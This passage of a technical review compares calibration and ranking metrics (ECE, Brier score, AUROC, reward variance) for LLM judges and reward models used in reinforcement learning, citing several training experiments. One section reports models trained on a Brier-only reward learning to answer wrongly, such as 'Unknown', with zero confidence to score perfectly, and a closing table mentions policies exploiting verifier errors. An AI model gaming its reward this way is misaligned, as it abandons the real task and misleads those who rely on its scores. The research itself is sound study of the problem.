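On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose by about 0.10 but ECE did not improve. On TriviaQA, the probe was slightly better calibrated but ranked the answers less well. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, it was slightly better on both metrics. These AUROCs compare answers across different questions, so much of the large gain on TriviaQA may come from recognizing unfamiliar topics. A scale with only eleven steps would also produce many ties within a group.

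### When the model also controls the answers

A model that writes the answers as well as judging them can change the uncertainty term. If it always answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, its Brier score is a perfect 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models learn to do this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the only reward, accuracy dropped to nearly zero on all four datasets, and some of the models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A constant confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated when every answer is wrong, but AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to rank above the wrong ones.

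Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers, as RLCR does, removes the incentive if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states p, a penalty of weight k gives an expected reward of

p − k·p(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. For p = 0.3, trying earns 0.09 with k = 1 but −0.12 with k = 2, so giving up earns more under the heavier penalty. With k = 2, giving up earns more on any question the model would get right less than half the time. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

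| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As predicted, the heavier penalty caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on hard questions. But on one mathematics dataset it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, and on another it left accuracy on hard questions at 32%, although the model should have given up on many of them. The formula describes the best policy under the reward, but training doesn't always produce that policy.

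This problem doesn't affect a judge that only scores another model's answers, so a plain Brier or logarithmic score is safe for training one.

### A confidence that collapsed to one value

Finlay and colleagues compared several ways of training confidence under the same conditions. The results below are for a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Each method trains confidence to match either the correctness of the individual answer or the share of correct answers among those sampled for the question.

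| When the model states its confidence | Target | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | share correct | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| After answering | share correct | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| After answering (RLCR) | own correctness | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER), late confidence shown | own correctness | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

The model in the first row is a real example of Judge A. Its accuracy was 82.8%, so stating 0.828 every time would give a Brier score of 0.142, almost exactly its actual score. It looks as good as CALIBER if we consider only ECE. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached an AUROC of 0.681, so training this way doesn't always cause the collapse.

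CALIBER's early confidence also collapsed to a few values when Finlay and colleagues trained it alongside the other rewards from the start. Stating 0.7 when the target is 0.6 lowers the confidence reward by only 0.01, whereas a correct answer raises the correctness reward by 1. The confidence reward therefore had little influence on the advantages. Finlay and colleagues fixed this by first training the early confidence without the correctness reward, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

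The second and third rows show that a pooled AUROC is a poor measure of how useful a model is as a reward. The second row's target is the same for every answer to a question, so a model that learned it perfectly would score those answers equally and be useless as a reward. Yet the second row's AUROC is only 0.02 below RLCR's, and with the smaller model it is 0.04 higher.

Comparing CALIBER's confidence at the start and the end roughly removes the effect of difficulty, since the early confidence can't depend on the answer. On datasets outside its training subject, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points for correct answers and fell by 3.6 for wrong ones. If the early confidence fully captured difficulty, this would suggest a reward gap of about 0.09. The true gap is probably smaller, because reasoning may also reveal that a question is harder than it looked, which would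 lower the model's confidence in every answer to it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on correct labels can have the same effect as a scoring rule. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks and included judgments of whether the model's own answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on these judgments raises the probability of the right label, "Yes" or "No", which amounts to maximizing the logarithmic score.

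| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Direct preference optimization improved calibration but weakened discrimination. The contrast was sharper on grade-school mathematics, where ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Supervised fine-tuning improved both metrics. Better answers can't fully explain its gain in discrimination, because on trivia questions without reference texts AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 while accuracy fell slightly. The AUROCs are computed over the pooled questions in each task and then averaged over the tasks.

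Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.023 with reinforcement learning, which counts against Xie and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning inherently makes models overconfident. What the reward measures seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

Xie and colleagues also tested the division from the earlier true-or-false formula, dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Without any training, this raised AUROC on grade-school mathematics from 0.657 to 0.773. Unlike rescaling, the division can change the order of the answers, because the combined probability differs from one answer to another. For example, an answer with 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" scores 0.83, while an answer with 0.6 and 0.4 scores only 0.6, even though its probability of "Yes" is higher.

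### Widening the margin

Another option is to reward differences in confidence directly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, cut each reasoning trace at several points and had the model answer immediately from each point, four times. A small probe learned to predict the share of correct answers from the model's internal activations. Their method, RLCM, adds a margin to the correctness reward:

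margin = average confidence at good points − average confidence at bad points.

A point is good if at least half of the answers from it are correct. The margin trains the policy to write reasoning in which the probe can tell good points from bad ones. It mostly compares points within one trace, not different answers to a question. The exception is a trace with only one kind of point, because the average for the missing kind counts as zero. If the average confidence in such a trace is 0.8, the margin is +0.8 when all the points are good and −0.8 when all are bad.

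Across five mathematics benchmarks, ECE averaged 0.091 with RLCM, 0.130 with ordinary GRPO and 0.101 before training. Most of the benefit may come from checking confidence during the reasoning instead of only at the end. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, ECE was 0.224 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence, 0.064 with the same penalty at intermediate points, and 0.061 with the margin. The margin's advantage was clearer on two other benchmarks.

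Wang and colleagues judge the method by calibration error, but they also compare answers to the same question in a voting experiment. Weighting each vote by its confidence raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% with RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% with GRPO, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% with RLCR. These small differences suggest that RLCM's confidence distinguishes answers to the same question somewhat better than confidence from GRPO or RLCR.

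### Asking after the reasoning

A judge that gives its confidence before the reasoning can base it only on the question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two models for their confidence before they solved a problem and again after they saw their own answer.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
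| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude's gain in mathematics is the only one for which the confidence intervals of the two AUROCs do not overlap. On logic puzzles, seeing the answer greatly improved GPT-5.4's calibration but barely changed its AUROC, while Claude got worse on both metrics.

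Each model answered each question once, so these AUROCs only compare answers to different questions. Choosing by AUROC would mean asking Claude for its confidence on logic puzzles before it solves them, but that confidence would be useless as a reward because it can't depend on the answer Claude goes on to give.

Thinking about the answer before rating it may help too. RLCR's model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. That is only slightly better than the Brier score of about 0.236 it would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Some of the increase in Brier score comes from worse calibration, but some probably comes from worse ranking of answers.

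### Combining several samples

Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Averaging a model's stated confidence with the level of agreement among several answers improved the ranking of answers in mathematics and in other subjects.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
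| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both signals, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two samples works better than using either signal alone with eight. Sampling new answers seems to help more than rating the same answer repeatedly. When Damani and colleagues averaged the confidences from several analyses of the same answer, the Brier score improved only modestly because the confidences hardly varied.

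Del and colleagues don't report ECE, since neither signal is meant as a probability. They compute AUROC across questions, using one majority answer for each, so it measures how well the combined signal picks out questions the model gets wrong. To use agreement as a reward, a judge could solve the question itself several times and reward each of the policy's answers with the share of its own solutions that match. If six of the judge's eight solutions end in 42, an answer of 42 would get a reward of 0.75. The judge could use the same eight solutions for the whole group, so it wouldn't need to generate more when there are more answers. But if the judge usually makes the same mistake as the policy, the wrong answer would get a higher reward than the correct one.

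## Which metric predicts a better-trained model

Most of the methods in the last section were evaluated by the metrics themselves. Learning which metric matters for training requires training a policy with each of several judges, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. Such experiments are expensive, so they usually cover only a few judges, with one training run each.

### Two judges built on the same model

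In their main experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor changed only the reward between training runs. Both work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they favor. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each. For comparison, they also used rewards based on reference answers, as a ceiling, and on coin flips, as a floor.

The other two runs used judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Both judges used the same prompt, the same averaging over option orders, and Platt scaling fitted on the same labelled answers. The decision judge, described earlier, has an extra output layer trained to choose among options. The softmax judge takes its confidence from the model's ordinary token probabilities for the two option letters.

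| Reward | MATH500 after 50 steps | MATH500 after 100 steps | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Only correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | 72.2% | | | | |
| Coin flips | 71.2% | 72.8% | | | | |
| Softmax judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | 52.3% |
| Decision judge | 73.9% | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | 59.3% |
| Reference answers | 74.4% | 76.9% | | | | |

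The metrics are on-policy because the researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the references. The last column covers groups with exactly one correct answer among the eight. Random ranking would put the correct answer first in 12.5% of these groups.

The decision judge is better than the softmax judge on all four metrics, and its policy had a higher final score. Because it leads on all four, the experiment can't show which metric matters. The decision judge also produced larger advantages. In groups with one correct answer, it gave that answer 47% more advantage than the softmax judge did.

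The Platt scaling may be part of the reason. Its fitted slope is 1.04 for the decision judge and 0.72 for the softmax judge. Raw confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.85 and 0.06 for the decision judge, but 0.69 and 0.09 for the softmax judge, so the scaling pushes the softmax judge's scores closer together. Closer scores mean smaller updates because the algorithm doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

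The lengths of the trained policies' MATH500 answers fit this explanation. Training on reference answers or the decision judge increased the average from 837 tokens to about 1,050. The policy trained on the softmax judge averaged 856 tokens, so it had changed much less. Either smaller updates or worse ranking could have caused this.

A cleaner test would train one policy on the decision judge's confidences and another on a stretched or compressed version of them, which would change the calibration but keep the ranking. If the algorithm divided by the standard deviation, a linear rescaling would leave the advantages unchanged, so any difference between the policies would be due to chance. Without that division, the test would show how much the scale matters at a given learning rate.

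It isn't even clear that the decision judge trained a better policy. Its policy leads the softmax judge's by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1. That interval reflects the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, since each reward had only one run. After 50 steps, the softmax judge's policy was ahead by 0.9 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one checkpoint twice and got scores nearly a point apart. They make no claim about which judge trains better policies.

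A better ranking also had limited room to help, because only 43% of the groups (about 1,400 in the whole run) contained both right and wrong answers.

The experiment shows that the decision judge's reward was informative, since the policy trained on it beat the coin-flip policy by 4.0 points (interval 2.1 to 6.1). It also shows that a reward can be imperfect on every metric and still train about as well as reference answers over 100 steps, at least for this policy.

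### Did overconfidence hold back the run on hard problems?

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's reward was its confidence plus partial credit for the share of the solution before the first error. A third run gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the reference and partial credit to the rest.

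| Reward | MATH500 after 25 steps | MATH500 after 50 steps | Accuracy on training problems, last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 75.0% | 75.3% | 23.0% |
| Decision judge with partial credit | 72.3% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Reference answers with partial credit | 71.9% | 75.7% | 21.6% |

The policy trained with the judge scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained on reference answers, with an interval for the difference of −2.9 to +0.5. Agnihotri and Kapoor consider the shortfall real because the judge's policy was also less accurate on the training problems. They attribute it to overconfidence, since the judge's average confidence was 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. They propose recalibrating the judge on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

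The evidence given is that correct answers receive an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than between the rewards of 1 and 0 that reference answers give. But these averages seem to include the partial credit, because with 17% of answers correct, the overall average reward is 0.17 × 0.73 + 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.46, well above the average confidence of 0.28.

We can estimate the confidences behind them. In a separate test on failed answers to these problems, the judge placed the first error about halfway through, for an average progress of 0.51. Half of that, 0.255, is the partial credit for an answer with a confidence of zero. If progress is unrelated to confidence, the average confidence in wrong answers was

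(0.41 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) = 0.21.

Correct answers must then have had an average confidence of about 0.63 for the overall average to be 0.28. The gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers was therefore about 0.42, and partial credit narrowed it to 0.32.

Recalibration would probably have made the gap smaller still. The judge gave more than 0.5 to 65% of the correct answers and to 9% or 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose for simplicity that it used only two confidence levels, which would have to be about 0.90 and 0.14 to match the estimated averages. About 58% of the answers at the higher level would be correct, and 7% of those at the lower level. Perfect recalibration would change the levels to 0.58 and 0.07, and the average gap between correct and wrong answers would fall from 0.42 to 0.28. The ranking would stay the same, but the smaller gap would make the policy learn more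 slowly in an algorithm that only subtracts the group average.

These gaps are between answers pooled across all the problems, and they may be smaller within groups. But the sketch shows why overconfidence is a doubtful explanation. Raising every confidence by the same amount has no effect in GRPO, and this judge's overconfidence may even have widened the gap.

Partial credit more plausibly explains at least some of the shortfall. The run that added partial credit to the reference answers didn't use the judge's confidence, but it also started slowly, scoring 71.9% after 25 steps. On the training problems, it finished 1.4 points behind the run with reference answers alone, compared with 3.4 points for the judge's run. However, its final MATH500 score was the highest of the three, so partial credit doesn't seem to do lasting harm.

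The judge also ranked answers less well on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.89, and missed a third of the correct answers at a cut-off of 0.5. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a verifier that works without reference answers, which rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Recalibration wouldn't make a judge recognize a correct solution that it can't follow.

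The two experiments also differ in their training problems, reward formula and number of steps, so comparing them can't show how much a higher ECE or a lower AUROC harms the trained model.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

An older experiment tested more metrics, though its rewards came from reward models trained on human preferences instead of from a judge's confidence. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Arena score, which works like a chess rating.

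The researchers computed 12 metrics for each reward model. Seven use people's votes on 16,038 pairs of answers. One of these is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the same answer as the voter. Others compare the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots with the ranking from the votes. The remaining five measure how well the reward model recognizes correct answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. These include AUROC and the accuracy of picking the best of up to 32 answers.

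Human preference accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. AUROC and pairwise accuracy were the best predictors among the five correctness metrics. The correlations between rankings of the 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value. The table shows three of the metrics.

| Reward model | Arena score after training | Accuracy on human preferences | AUROC on correctness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
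| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.682 | 0.07 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.615 | 0.10 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.602 | 0.20 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.619 | 0.20 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.599 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.602 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.547 | 0.07 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.620 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.605 | 0.14 |

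Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Across the table, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy, 0.63 for AUROC and −0.06 for the Brier score.

This is weaker evidence for ranking metrics and against the Brier score than it first appears. The Brier score here measures how well the reward model's confidence that one chatbot is better than another matches the ranking from the votes. A Brier score for a judge's confidence that individual answers are correct might have predicted the outcome better or worse.

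The training method also ruled out any effect of calibration. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimization on 8,000 prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer, as the better one, with an answer at a randomly chosen lower rank. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores would produce the same pairs and therefore the same trained model. The experiment can therefore compare ranking metrics, but it can't show how much ranking matters relative to scale.

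Frick and colleagues used an unusually favorable form of AUROC for a ranking metric. Before computing it, they rescaled each reward model's scores for each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They also left out most prompts that the answering model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. These steps remove most of what a pooled AUROC gains from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Pairwise accuracy compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, so it is nearly the same measure as WQD.

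Nine models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.71 from one of 0.63. With that sample size, the 95% interval for 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B alone lowers the correlation to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.38 for AUROC. The Arena score also measures what people like, so a metric based on human preferences has an advantage over one based on correctness.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average across categories did. The correlation reached 0.80 when they used accuracy as the metric. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. That is plausible, but they got the 0.80 figure by trying many ways of combining the categories on the same nine models.

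Agnihotri and Kapoor later used the correctness part of this dataset to compare their own judges. On these fixed answers, the decision judge's AUROC was 0.809 and the softmax judge's was 0.709, a difference of 0.100. On the policy's own answers during training, the difference was only 0.013. One likely reason is that the training data included many problems that the policy nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which both judges could tell apart. The benchmark also covered subjects other than mathematics. A judge's large lead on a benchmark can therefore shrink in training, or at least appear to when measured by pooled AUROC.

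### When a better benchmark score stops helping

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests ranking accuracy over a much wider range of areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One section has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The score there also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

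The benchmark scores were used to predict two outcomes. The first was accuracy in best-of-16 selection, in which the model Tulu 3 8B SFT writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with this accuracy on seven sets of tasks.

The second outcome came from reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, and each run took 16 GPUs for two days. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The results fall into four groups.

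| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately weak | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

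In the first group, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made no visible difference to the trained policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 led to a policy score of 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 led to 59.8. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on Llama and barely improved the policy.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72, but without the three weak reward models it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a reward model that is too poor to use, but choosing the highest-scoring of the others would have produced one of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores, including the two from Frick and colleagues' dataset.

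They attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, and recommend building the reward model on a model from the same family as the policy. The Llama-based reward models still did poorly when training used a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Poor ranking of the policy's first answers doesn't seem to be the cause. The 16 candidates came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. Two other explanations remain. These reward models may have scored the policy's answers to the training prompts too similarly, which would fit Razin and colleagues' result that the best reward model depends on the policy. Or they may have ranked the policy's answers well at first but worse as the policy changed. Malik and colleagues cite the work on reward variance but don't report the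 variance of their own reward models, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

The difference between the two outcomes makes sense because best-of-16 selection uses only the ranking, while PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are and on answers that the policy starts to write only during training.

### A large difference in AUROC and a small one in the trained policy

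In their work on rewards based on reference answers, Yu and colleagues compared three rewards by AUROC. They sampled eight responses per question from a separate model and had people mark which were correct. They kept 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones that had both correct and incorrect responses, and ranked the responses to each question separately so that question difficulty couldn't inflate the AUROC.

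The first reward is a rule-based checker that compares the answer with the reference. The second is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to make the same comparison. The third is Yu and colleagues' own reward, the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer. The last column gives the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four general benchmarks after training with each reward.

| Reward | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general questions | Score after training |
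|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | | 44.9 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.95 | 0.61 | 54.7 |
| Verifier model | 0.92 | 0.69 | 54.8 |
| Probability of the reference answer | at least 2% higher than the verifier | at least 20% higher than the verifier | 56.1 |

The probability reward's AUROC on general questions was at least 0.83 if the 20% is relative, or at least 0.89 if it means percentage points. Either way, it ranks responses far better than the other two rewards, and the policy trained with it scored highest. But that policy led the one trained with the rule-based checker by only 1.4 points. The lead was also 1.4 points for Gemma 2 2B, but 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

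For a reward of 0 or 1, the earlier formula AUROC = (1 + J)/2 gives the rule-based checker a J of 0.22. Training with it still came with a gain of nearly ten points, which fits the theory that a small positive J slows training without reversing it. Most of its errors were also the less harmful kind, rejecting correct answers in unexpected wording. But Yu and colleagues didn't train with random rewards for comparison, so part of the gain may have come from learning to format answers.

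The comparison has other weaknesses. A different research group, using its own training setup, trained the policy on the verifier model's judgments. The probability reward's run also used the filter for low-spread questions, so some of its 1.4-point lead over the rule-based checker could come from the filter instead of the better ranking.

In a second comparison, Yu and colleagues changed only how the token probabilities are combined. When they used the likelihood of the whole reference answer instead of the average token probability, scores fell from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva. Both lower scores are below the untrained model's 41.4 and 37.6.

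The likelihood's lower AUROC is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rule-based checker raised both scores despite its AUROC of 0.61. Another problem is that the likelihood multiplies token probabilities, so a small change in one unlikely token can change the reward severalfold. Suppose one response gives three reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The averages are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55, but the products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference. With long reference answers, most products are close to zero, and the few larger ones can dominate the update.

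Yu and colleagues also added their reward to the rule-based reward on mathematics questions, where the checker was already accurate. The score rose from 44.8 to 48.8 on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0 to 49.0 on Minerva. They had hoped that finer distinctions would help, such as treating 199 as a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200, but these results don't settle whether they do.

### What each metric detects

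No single metric predicts the result of training. We can rule out relying on ECE without an experiment, since Judge A had a perfect ECE and produced no update. The evidence for the alternatives is weaker. A judge must rank answers to the same question correctly to some degree, but beyond a modest level, the scale of its scores and its match with the policy seem to matter at least as much. The table shows what each metric detects and how far training experiments support it.

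| Metric | What it detects | What it misses | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Confidence that is too high or too low | Whether right and wrong answers to a question get different scores | The better-calibrated of two judges may have trained a slightly better policy, but it also ranked answers better (Agnihotri and Kapoor). In weighted voting, which involves no training, the method with the best ECE helped least (Taubenfeld and colleagues). |
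| Brier score | Calibration and resolution combined | Which of the two is responsible for a change | The same two judges, with the same problem. The version that failed to predict Arena scores measured something else (Frick and colleagues). |
| Resolution | How far accuracy varies between confidence levels | Whether the higher scores go to the right answers, and whether the variation lies within questions | These experiments don't report it separately. |
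| Pooled AUROC | Ranking of answers over a whole dataset | How much of the ranking is due to question difficulty, and how far apart the scores are | 0.956 against 0.943, with an uncertain difference between the policies (Agnihotri and Kapoor). |
| WQD and other same-question rankings | Whether right answers outrank wrong ones within a group | The size of the differences, and changes in the policy's answers | Useful for ruling out very poor reward models, but not for choosing among good ones (Malik and colleagues). A much higher AUROC came with a gain of 1.4 to 4.1 points (Yu and colleagues). |
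| Reward variance | Whether scores within a group differ enough to drive an update | Whether the differences reflect correctness | Correlation of 0.83 with improvement in one experiment, but 0.26 to 0.41 in four replications (Razin and colleagues). |
| Reward gap | Average direction and strength of the push towards right answers | Noise, and rare wrong answers with very high scores | Indirect. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted improvement well in four of five experiments (Razin and colleagues). |
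| Youden's index (J) | Direction and approximate speed of learning from a yes-or-no reward | Repeated errors that the policy can learn to trigger | Its sign predicted the direction when errors were random (Rad and colleagues). Policies that found exploitable errors got stuck or collapsed, sometimes from a low initial error rate (Gupta and Joshi). |
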